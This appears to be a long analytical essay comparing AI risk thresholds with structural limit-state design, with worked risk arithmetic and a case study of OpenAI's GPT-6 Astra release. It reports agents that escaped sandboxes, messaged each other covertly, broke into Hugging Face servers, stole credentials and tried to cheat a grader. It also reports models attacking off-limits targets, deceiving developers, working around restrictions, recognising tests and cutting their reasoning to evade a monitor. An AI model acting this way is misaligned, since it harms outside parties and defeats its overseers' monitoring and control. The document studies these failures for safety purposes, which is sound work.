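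The chance that the model's weights are stolen limits how much the other safeguards can reduce risk. Suppose those safeguards reduce risk a thousandfold while they work, but there is a 1% chance each year that a thief makes the weights available to every attacker. The expected risk is then about 1.1% of the unprotected level, compared with 0.1% if theft were impossible. Better filters would hardly lower that figure, so the developer would have to improve the security of the weights.

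### Evidence from use

Records of real use avoid some of the problems with tests because they cover what real attackers and ordinary users choose to do. But misuse reports include only the misuse that somebody noticed. If a company improves its monitoring, the number of cases it reports may rise even as actual misuse falls.

Incident counts may mix harm with the possibility of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), records the release of the model itself. A rising number of entries could therefore reflect more releases or more news coverage.

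Reports of problems can also arrive late. AISI began a routine hacking evaluation on 25 July 2026 and told OpenAI nine days later, on 3 August, that some models had gone beyond the limits of the test. AISI identified 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The report took this long even though professionals were running the test in a controlled environment, so a company that relies on its customers to notice and report problems may wait longer.

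Even a complete record would say little about very rare events. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

A record of 200 attempted attacks without a success is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt. At 200 attempts a year, that would mean up to three successes a year, which is 300 times the limit of 0.01 a year used in earlier examples. The developer would need about 60,000 attempts without a success to show from the record alone that the risk was below that limit. Collecting them would take 300 years at the same rate, and models, safeguards and attackers would change long before then.

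The same bound helps reconcile Anthropic's two results from 2025. Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, so finding one in the next 3,700 hours should not have been a surprise, even if the two versions had been equally strong. For the final 2026 version, finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000. A million similar attempts by the public could then produce up to about 15, and if the finder of even one published it, others could use it. The true bound is looser, because many of the 198,000 attempts were probably variations on the same idea by the same person.

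A clean record can also have causes other than good safeguards. Perhaps few people tried to misuse the model, or those who did lacked laboratory skill. If many more people try next year, the old record will be a poor guide to the risk.

Evidence from use is much stronger for common failures than for rare ones. If a developer checks 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no dangerous answer that its filters missed, it can be 95% confident that such answers occur in fewer than about one conversation in 10,000, provided its reviewers would recognise them. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, up to about 10,000 conversations a day could still contain one.

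## GPT-6 Astra: tested in one configuration, released in another

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking, the top level on its scale. In OpenAI's tests, the default version completed 2.4% of requests to turn a software flaw into a demonstration attack, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%. The release therefore relied on safeguards to restrict an ability OpenAI considered extremely dangerous. Less than two months earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test that deliberately omitted such safeguards.

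### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. Each task gives a model a known software flaw, and the model has to build a working attack and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect its products to estimate the models' maximum ability.

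Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents exploited weaknesses in a shared internal service to leave each other messages and get online. Some then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for answers to the test. By 11 July they were running their own code on its servers, and they then took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running the prototype did most of this, but agents running Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset.

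The difficulty of the test contributed to the break-in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they worked.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days investigating at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Greenblatt, one of the researchers, counts about 1,200 agents between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI's scoring program didn't include the check they were trying to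 pass, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen some forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. Staff closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm followed on 19 July, eight days after agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

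### Astra's rating and release

Astra was not involved in the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its new model.

By then OpenAI had already slowed down. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then gradually restored this work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. After 7 August, it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August, as was OpenAI's largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September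 and released it two days later.

The strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from OpenAI's own experts, who asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. According to OpenAI, it found previously unknown flaws in both. It took 29 hours to break the protections of a browser build that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. The attack on the operating system took 12 hours.

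Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 most realistic challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems, so the published evidence left some doubt about whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI chose the higher rating, much as supporters of capability thresholds would want.

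OpenAI had tested Astra's advanced hacking capabilities, but at launch it made them available only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI expected its safeguards to also interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### Which version each figure describes

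OpenAI's main figures for Astra come from several configurations, and most of them do not describe the product as sold:

| What OpenAI measured | Configuration | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a demonstration attack that the model completed | Default access | 5% | 2.4% |
| The same requests | Daybreak Blue, for approved defenders | 90% | 92% |
| Hacking jailbreak prompts that the model refused | The model without its production filters | 59% | 91.5% |
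| Simulated tests in which the model went after off-limits targets | No production safeguards | 56% | None |
| Staff coding tasks with a serious misbehaviour flag | Simulated internal use | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first two rows show why a model with a higher capability rating can have a lower estimated risk as deployed. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but its default version completed fewer of these requests. However, the requests tested whether defenders could do their work, and an attacker would disguise a request or split it into harmless-looking parts.

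OpenAI's headline capability scores were also measured with Daybreak Blue access. With it, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspects that Astra's familiarity with some of the older flaws inflated the score, so it also built a test from 20 newer ones. Astra again clearly beat Sol on that test.

Even Daybreak Blue does not show Astra's worst-case capability. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced hacking requests in a test where the further-trained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Someone who stole Astra's weights and trained away its refusals might therefore get more out of it than these scores suggest. Underestimating its capability would not change its rating, since Critical is the highest level, but it would affect estimates of the harm a theft could cause.

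The jailbreak figures come from the same test of fixed attack prompts as Sol's low biology score. The share of hacking prompts that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, and the product's filters should stop some of the rest. But new attacks may work better against Astra than these older ones. OpenAI searched for new methods and found more jailbreaks that drew out help with building attacks, which it says it addressed. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

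For the test with off-limits targets, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the systems around them. A model could get this flag only by attacking something outside its assignment, as the agents had done in July. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and in 59.6% when OpenAI ran an updated version. Astra never tried, and solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of cases.

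OpenAI cautions that these rates describe the model without its cyber safeguards, not in normal production use. They are therefore a poor guide to how Sol would behave for customers. But they are highly relevant to OpenAI's own testing, because the July agents also ran without production safeguards.

Astra did not repeat its clean result in an AISI test that simulated difficult hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

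One change to the instructions reduced the rate about thirtyfold, so a propensity figure describes a model in a particular setting. Astra also often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected the model's actions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognised a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

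### Whether production safeguards would have stopped the break-in

On 1 September OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had published three findings that support this:

- In a new test based on ExploitGym, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.
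- A second model that reviews risky commands would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.
- The monitoring system in use by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The first finding is strong evidence that the configuration matters, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents are running. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack the surrounding systems, about six still would after the reduction. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to help many others.

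The third finding is about a later system than the one OpenAI had in July. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve a monitor for its investigation. If the deployed system has the same improvements, the test mainly shows that the system can recognise an attack its designers have already studied.

Someone would also have had to act on an alert for it to prevent the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, a day's warning would probably have been enough to prevent the break-in.

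OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible, though OpenAI has not shown it conclusively. The claim supports judging a model together with its safeguards. But a limit on the risk of released products would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

### Testing is also a use of the model

Developers who set thresholds on unsafeguarded capability have to test models without some of their safeguards, and these tests can cause harm. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 test runs, the model tries to attack outside systems in half of them, and isolation stops 99.9% of those attempts. The expected number of escapes is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5. If clearer instructions made such attempts 100 times rarer, the expected number would fall to 0.005.

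That calculation treats the attempts as independent. Agents that share what they learn can turn one escape into many, so the developer also has to keep them from communicating.

OpenAI tested Astra on software similar to some of the programs it uses internally to isolate models. Astra broke through 10 of the 22 targets, and Sol broke through one. OpenAI has further barriers behind this software, but the result suggests that isolation that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor.

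Anthropic and Meta have had similar problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Constantin reports. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

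On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

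In one of these cases, Fortune reported in October, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it needed no advanced hacking skill to send the tip. A rule that required careful containment only above a high capability threshold would not have covered this case.

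Developers can reduce the danger without giving up worst-case tests, because only some safeguards lower a model's score. Refusals and misuse filters lower it, so testers have to remove them. Monitoring does not affect the score unless it stops a run, and clearly stating which systems are off limits should not hide a model's skill at the assigned task. OpenAI could have estimated maximum ability in July with its monitors running.

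OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power such work needs. Tests of Astra also showed a weakness in monitors that read only a model's reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack an off-limits target and mentioned such a monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack in that test. Monitors are much less reliable against deliberate underperformance, which may involve no suspicious action.

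### The release and OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's written rule required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had set a standard for the safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also described this commitment. OpenAI instead paused some of the work on Astra and continued the rest.

The company considers this consistent with its rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. On this reading, the security requirements from August were the missing standard, and each part of the work could resume once it met them. By the time OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it had also concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Its leaders made that decision after the Safety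 Advisory Group reviewed an internal report, a summary of which is public.

This reading is reasonable given the rule's purpose, but it interprets the wording generously. OpenAI's separate framework for regulators treats a model as having reached a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it has. By that logic, the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered all further development of Astra. OpenAI was still introducing the stricter controls at that point, and it paused only the work that did not meet them.

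The larger problem is that OpenAI had not published that standard, so outsiders could not compare its long list of protections and test results with any prior commitment. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient in the same statement, while a new round of attacks on those safeguards was still under way.

In July, before the release, The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* had argued that AI companies' safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and that the companies write the standards by which others judge them. OpenAI's handling of Astra only partly fits that description. The company delayed some of its most important training at considerable cost, but decided for itself when the delay had been long enough. According to Constantin, it had dissolved its preparedness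 team in July.

Other critics dispute how OpenAI interprets its evidence. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* accepts the Critical rating and most of OpenAI's main safety claims, but argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Apollo's finding that Astra often recognised tests gives this argument some support. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that the company treated the Hugging Face incident as a mostly ordinary problem and that its technical report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, though the accompanying blog post quoted some. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on the outside investigators and suggested that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents.

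OpenAI also released Astra knowing it would be harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's written reasoning was shorter and less revealing, and in tests it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alerts when instructed to hide sabotage. OpenAI argued that the model's better behaviour mattered more, and that monitoring was a second layer of protection. It promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not say what the limit was.

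## Whether limit-state design fits AI thresholds

Structural engineers use separate loads, limits and margins for collapse and for everyday use. To do the same for AI, a developer first has to decide what counts as collapse for an AI system.

### Raw capability as the collapse check

In the obvious comparison, a model's capability without safeguards corresponds to the ultimate limit state, and the released model's behaviour corresponds to the serviceability limit state. This has some appeal because developers test capability under extreme conditions, much as engineers check for collapse under heavy loads.

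But an engineer runs both checks on the same finished structure. The office beam in the earlier example kept its supports while the engineer lowered the load from 25.5 to 18 kN per metre. A developer who switches off a model's refusals and filters changes the structure rather than the load. Any building would fail a collapse check that removed all its columns, so the check couldn't show which buildings are safe to use.

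Capability is also not a failure in itself, because a model that can write attack code does no harm until someone uses that ability or the model acts on it. Similarly, whether a structure fails depends on its loads as well as its strength.

The comparison's worst flaw is that it treats disasters involving released models as service failures. If someone jailbreaks a public model and uses it to make a weapon, that would count as a problem of everyday use, like a sagging floor. EN 1990 sets much looser targets for service failures than for collapse, so a developer who followed the comparison would apply the looser targets to the most serious harms.

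The comparison works better for open-weight models. Anyone can remove their refusals, so the version without safeguards counts as a finished structure. A helpful-only model under test is more like a half-built frame, which engineers check separately because it can fall during construction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a similar temporary condition.

### Safeguards as the resistance

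A better comparison treats attempts at misuse as the load and safeguards as the resistance. Capability belongs on the load side because it makes each attempt more dangerous. When there is no attacker, the load comes from tasks in which the model acts harmfully, and monitoring and containment are the resistance.

| In a building | For an AI model | Closest match in current frameworks |
|---|---|---|
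| Load | Attempts at misuse, and harmful actions the model starts itself | Capability assessments; Google may also consider how often people have attempted the misuse |
| Resistance | Refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules | OpenAI's Safeguards Report; Google's residual risk assessment |
| Ultimate limit state | Severe harm from a determined attack or from the deployed model's own actions | OpenAI's definition of severe harm; the EU Code's decision on whether a risk is acceptable |
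| Serviceability limit state | Ordinary work that the model wrongly blocks or does badly | General statements about proportionality, with no limit |
| Accidental design situation | Stolen weights, a universal jailbreak or a filter that isn't running | Google's recommended security levels; the EU Code's margin for lost safeguards |
| Temporary condition | Training, and tests with safeguards off | OpenAI's rules for developing Critical models |
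| Consequence class | The scale of the possible harm | Partly, Google's Tracked and Critical levels |
| Partial factors | A separate multiplier for each uncertainty | The EU Code lists uncertainties but gives no numbers |
| Target reliability | The accepted chance of severe harm | None |

Current AI frameworks have counterparts for most of the structure of limit-state design but few of its numbers. They also barely cover everyday use. A recital in the EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* encourages companies to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Google wants proportionate safeguards that balance safety with innovation. Neither text sets a maximum for how much legitimate work a model may block.

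A developer could agree on that maximum with the people affected, just as EN 1990 leaves most service criteria for buildings to be agreed with the client. Biologists and security staff would probably need separate limits. Some service failures could also be dangerous. A model could refuse to help a hospital stop a cyberattack, much as a railway bridge can twist enough to derail a train without breaking.

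Accidental situations have a partial counterpart in Google's framework. Google reasons that if a model that reached its hacking level were stolen, automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage, so the cost of security above level 2+ is probably not justified. An engineer might similarly argue that a floor would survive the loss of a column because other parts could carry it. But the engineer would have to show this by calculation, whereas Google gives only a short rationale.

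### A worked check

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people make 200 attempts a year to misuse a model for a particular kind of attack. Without safeguards, each attempt would have a 2% chance of succeeding. The safeguards let 5% of attempts through. The limit is one successful attack a year, much looser than in earlier examples, to keep the arithmetic simple.

expected successes = 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year

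The developer then considers that its testers may have underestimated the model's capability by a factor of three, and that the safeguards may let through four times as many attempts as they did in tests.

| Case | Success without safeguards | Attempts that get through | Expected successes a year | Within the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results are correct | 2% | 5% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Capability is three times higher | 6% | 5% | 0.6 | Yes |
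| Safeguards leak four times as much | 2% | 20% | 0.8 | Yes |
| Both errors | 6% | 20% | 2.4 | No |
| Safeguards are lost | 2% | 100% | 4 | No |

The model would still meet the threshold with either error alone, but not with both, so it fails the check for severe harm if the developer uses 3 and 4 as partial factors. It would pass only if its safeguards let through no more than 8.3% of attempts in use (1 / (200 × 0.06)), which means no more than about 2.1% in tests.

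A stricter filter might achieve that but block more harmless requests. Suppose the current filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, the stricter one blocks 3% but lets through only 2% of attacks, and the service limit is 1% of harmless requests blocked. With both factors applied, the stricter filter gives 200 × 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.96 successful attacks a year, so it passes the safety check but fails the service check. The current filter passes only the service check. The developer therefore needs a more accurate filter, or could restrict access so that fewer people attempt an attack.

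Safety and usefulness rarely conflict so directly in buildings. A deeper beam is usually both stronger and stiffer, so it helps prevent both collapse and sagging. For AI, a service limit would show when a developer has made a product safe by making it much less useful.

### Removing one safeguard, or all of them

An average can make lost safeguards look unimportant. If the chance of losing them for a whole year is 1%, the expected number of successful attacks that year rises only from 0.2 to 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.238, and the model still appears to be well within the limit. An engineer who removes a column from a calculation instead estimates how bad things would be if the column were already lost. Doing the same with the safeguards gives four successful attacks a year.

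Engineers normally remove one part at a time. Suppose the model's refusals alone let through 20% of attempts and its filters alone let through 25%. If they fail independently, 5% get past both. Without the filters, the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.8 a year. Without the refusals, it is 200 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 1, exactly the limit. This model could lose either safeguard, but not both, and stay within the limit.

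The expected number of successes also depends on how long the safeguards are lost. If a company loses both safeguards for a month and then repairs them, the expected number for that year is 4/12 + 0.2 × 11/12 ≈ 0.52. If the repair takes three months, it is 1.15. A company cannot repair the safeguards on a stolen copy, so the higher rate would continue for as long as people found the model worth using.

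Unsafeguarded capability therefore still matters in limit-state design, because it determines how bad a complete loss of safeguards would be. The EU Code of Practice supports measuring capability both with and without safeguards. It requires companies, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators access to their most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

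### What an overall factor of five hides

The example's first result, 0.2, is five times below the limit. A developer could report this as a safety factor of five, but very different models can have the same factor. Compare the original model with a much more capable one behind better safeguards, and with a weak open-weight model that has none:

| | Original model | More capable model | Weak open-weight model |
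|---|---|---|---|
| Success without safeguards | 2% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Attempts that get through | 5% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Capability three times higher | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safeguards leak four times as much | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both errors | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Safeguards are lost | 4 | 40 | 0.2 |

The more capable model would be ten times as dangerous as the original if someone stole it. The open-weight model has no safeguards to lose, so its risk can exceed the limit only if its developer has misjudged its capability or the number of attackers. That developer should focus on capability tests, while the developer of the more capable model should put more into security.

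Structural engineers had similar problems with single safety factors. According to *The theory of homogeneity of nonlinear structural systems* (2022), critics in the 1950s repeatedly complained that these factors produced inefficient designs and uneven reliability.

Some writers on AI have also borrowed the single safety factor. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a bridge designer who divides the strength of the steel by 3 to allow for variation in the steel, extreme weather, future traffic and hard-to-predict oscillations. Holtman compares choosing this factor with deciding how much empty space to leave around the computer that runs an AI agent, so that sensors can detect anything approaching it. In both cases, one number covers both well-measured uncertainties and near-guesses.

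### When margins pile up

Separate factors make the assumptions visible, but multiplying them can exaggerate the danger. In the example, factors of 3 and 4 give a combined factor of 12. Suppose each covers all but the worst 5% of cases, the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the test results are as likely to be too high as too low. The factor that covers 95% of the combined errors is then

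exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 4)²)) ≈ 5.9

or about half of 12. The difference grows with the number of uncertainties. Five factors of 3 multiply to 243, but under the same assumptions a factor of about 12 would cover 95% of the combined errors.

However, if the same mistake causes both errors, they will tend to occur together. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the full factor of 12 is correct. Test scores may also be too low more often than too high. A developer that wants to use a smaller combined factor should therefore have evidence that its errors are independent and balanced.

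Whether a margin is excessive also depends on how much certainty the developer wants. Under the original assumptions, an overall factor of five leaves about a 7% chance that the true rate is above the limit, which happens to match the chance of lasting service damage that EN 1990 allows over 50 years. Meeting the standard's 50-year target for collapse, a β of 3.8, would take a factor of about 60. The comparison is loose, because a developer unknowingly exceeding a limit is a different kind of event from a beam breaking. But it shows that a combined factor of 12 could be wastefully cautious for one purpose and far too small for another.

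*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests several kinds of caution that could accumulate in this way. It suggests setting thresholds well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway, especially for models intended for open release, and comparing the threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty range instead of the average. It also advises leaving safeguards out of some thresholds entirely.

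Suppose a developer applied all three to the original model. If halving the threshold doubles the required margin, the upper estimate of capability is three times the average, and ignoring the safeguards lets 20 times as many attempts through, the combined factor is 2 × 3 × 20 = 120. A model with 0.2 expected successes a year would be treated as if it had 24. Ignoring the safeguards would be realistic for an open-weight model, but this model runs on a company's servers. The paper does warn against one form of excess caution, which is setting thresholds so low that any detectable gain in capability counts as intolerable. Such thresholds could discourage developers from looking for small gains.

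Excessive caution about one risk can increase others. Holtman's agent loses reward when anything comes too close to its computer. If the designer made this penalty enormous, the agent might divert all its resources to guarding the computer and endanger people who had no intention of attacking it. A company that puts all its effort into one exaggerated threat could also neglect others, though the cause would be its limited budget rather than a reward penalty.

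Engineers can avoid counting the same caution twice. Steel, for example, needs no additional material factor because its standard strength value is already very cautious. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which proposes margins of safety for general-purpose AI, notes that cautious worst-case assumptions can justify a lower safety factor. A developer that has already fine-tuned its model as an attacker would could therefore use a smaller safety factor for capability.

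Engineers also reduce secondary loads because several loads rarely peak together. A developer could similarly apply the full factor for one uncertainty and, say, the square root of the factor for the other. Applying the safeguards factor in full gives a combined factor of 4 × √3 ≈ 6.9, while applying the capability factor in full gives 3 × √4 = 6. The larger combined factor gives about 1.4 successful attacks a year, so the example model still fails, but by much less than with the full factor of 12.

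The AI calculation is more sensitive to a mistake in any one of its inputs because its factors multiply, while loads on a beam add up. Doubling the variable load on the office beam from 8 to 16 kN per metre would raise the total from 18 to 26, or by 44%. Doubling the number of attempts on the model would double the expected number of successes.

### Attackers look for the weakest point

Strengthening a joint in a building has little effect on the wind load, but strengthening one of an AI system's safeguards can change the attacks the system faces, because an attacker who fails against one safeguard will look for a weaker one.

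Suppose half of the 200 attempts are made on a chat product that lets through 1%, and the other half on a coding tool that lets through 9%, for an average of 5%. Once attackers learn that the coding tool is weaker, they will all use it, and the expected number of successes will rise from 0.2 to 200 × 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.36. Blocking a larger share of attempts on the chat product will no longer lower that number.

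A developer can deal with this by calculating the risk for the weakest route it knows of. Engineers similarly assume that a movable load sits where it would do the most damage. Neither method covers a weakness that nobody has found, and attackers will keep looking for one.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a blog post by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, points out that engineers do build things to withstand adversaries. The author's former colleagues, for example, worked on guidance systems for nuclear missiles, but they understood their devices well enough to predict test results. One commenter suggested starting with very high reliability on narrow AI tasks. The author replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

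The objection is a strong reason not to treat a measured leak rate like the strength of steel. A filter that lets through 5% of known attacks may let through almost all attacks of a new kind. A partial factor can reasonably cover variations on attacks the developer has tested. For new kinds of attack, removing the safeguard from the calculation is more useful, because the developer then doesn't have to predict how someone will defeat it.

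### Calibration without a building tradition

The factors in EN 1990 are based on a long tradition of building. AI developers have only a few years of experience, with systems that change every few months, so any factor they choose now will be partly a guess.

Holtman's account of "safety cultures" is a partial reply. Safety cultures are the written and unwritten rules that let engineers make decisions when scientific methods can't settle a question. These rules may allow a number based partly on expert instinct, as long as everyone knows where it applies. They also change over time, sometimes because a disaster showed they were inadequate. AI companies could likewise adopt provisional factors and correct them as evidence accumulates.

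However, Holtman warns that some safety cultures are more concerned with limiting legal or financial liability than with safety. If competing companies agreed on a factor among themselves, it could reflect the same priorities. An outside body could reduce this risk by comparing each company's predictions with what happened after release. The EU Code already offers a basis for such comparisons, because the safety margin it requires must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

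Numbers from other safety-critical industries are less useful for setting AI thresholds than they seem. Many of these industries use safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function may fail. At the highest level, the function may fail no more than about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) considers how to adapt this kind of engineering to AI and finds that AI researchers have done little such work.

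But *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that engineers apply these numerical targets only to random hardware faults, such as a part wearing out. They treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that the same conditions can trigger it each time. For software, they choose safety measures according to the level required. A jailbreak is more like a software fault than a part wearing out. A numerical limit on AI safeguards would therefore go further than functional-safety practice does for software, and developers would also need to follow required design and testing methods.

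*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies lessons from critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to AI safety frameworks. Experience with those systems is more likely to help AI developers organise evidence than decide whether a capability factor should be 3 or 10.

### Capability that grows after release

A model's margin can shrink after release as people find better tools for it. If the chance of success in the example doubled every six months, the overall factor of five would be gone in about 14 months.

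Structural engineers face a milder version of this problem when a building's use changes or traffic on a bridge becomes heavier. They can recheck the structure for its new use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* notes that when a large margin is impractical, companies in other industries may add more frequent inspections and process controls. For AI, each approval could expire after a period based on how quickly the margin is shrinking.

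OpenAI's framework for regulators contains a promising start on this. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. If those conditions included numbers, such as a doubling of attempts or a certain score with a new tool, staff would know when to repeat the check.

A company that hosts its own model also has an advantage over the owner of a building, because it can strengthen a filter for every user in a day or withdraw the model. This makes a smaller initial margin easier to justify, provided the company watches for changes and responds quickly.

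### Failures that happen together

Buildings mostly fail one at a time. If 1,000 ordinary buildings each have a 7 in 100,000 chance of collapse over 50 years, the expected number of collapses is 0.07. A shared design fault could bring down many of them, but copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on the others if they have the same safeguards.

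Standard structural calculations don't fully solve this problem either. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) requires the engineer to specify how the variables depend on each other, but it examines only single components and leaves whole systems for later work. After the Ronan Point collapse, designers needed additional rules for whole buildings. Similarly, AI developers need to consider all copies of a model when they judge the consequences of failure.

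One commenter on the high-reliability engineering post suggests that running many copies could help, because a data centre full of AI systems could check one another, much as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This helps only if the systems make different mistakes. If they have the same weights, they may all miss the same attack or cooperate in a harmful plan.

A model can also attack its own safeguards. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a highly capable hacking model that can bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control all its other risks. OpenAI requires the case for its safeguards to hold up against any such ability or tendency it discovers. In a building, the equivalent would be a load that gets better at cutting through columns as it gets heavier. A developer can't treat capability and safeguard leakage as independent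 when higher capability also makes the safeguards leak more.

### Specifying what the model should do

According to the high-reliability engineering post, engineers need to know exactly what a product should do in every situation that matters. For example, a bridge should stay up and not sway too far under certain loads. Nobody could write a similar specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would come from doing things that people had not thought of.

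A commenter replied that engineers can specify just the outcomes they want to prevent. The author had anticipated this reply, arguing that a capable AI might find loopholes in a list of prohibitions and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably follow their spirit.

Limit-state design needs only a clear definition of failure, so part of the method still applies despite this objection. A developer can define unauthorised access to an outside company's servers as a failure without describing everything the model should do instead. Estimating how likely that failure is in a new situation is much harder. For now, the comparison is more convincing for specific kinds of misuse, such as help with a known weapon, than for harmful plans a model might develop itself.

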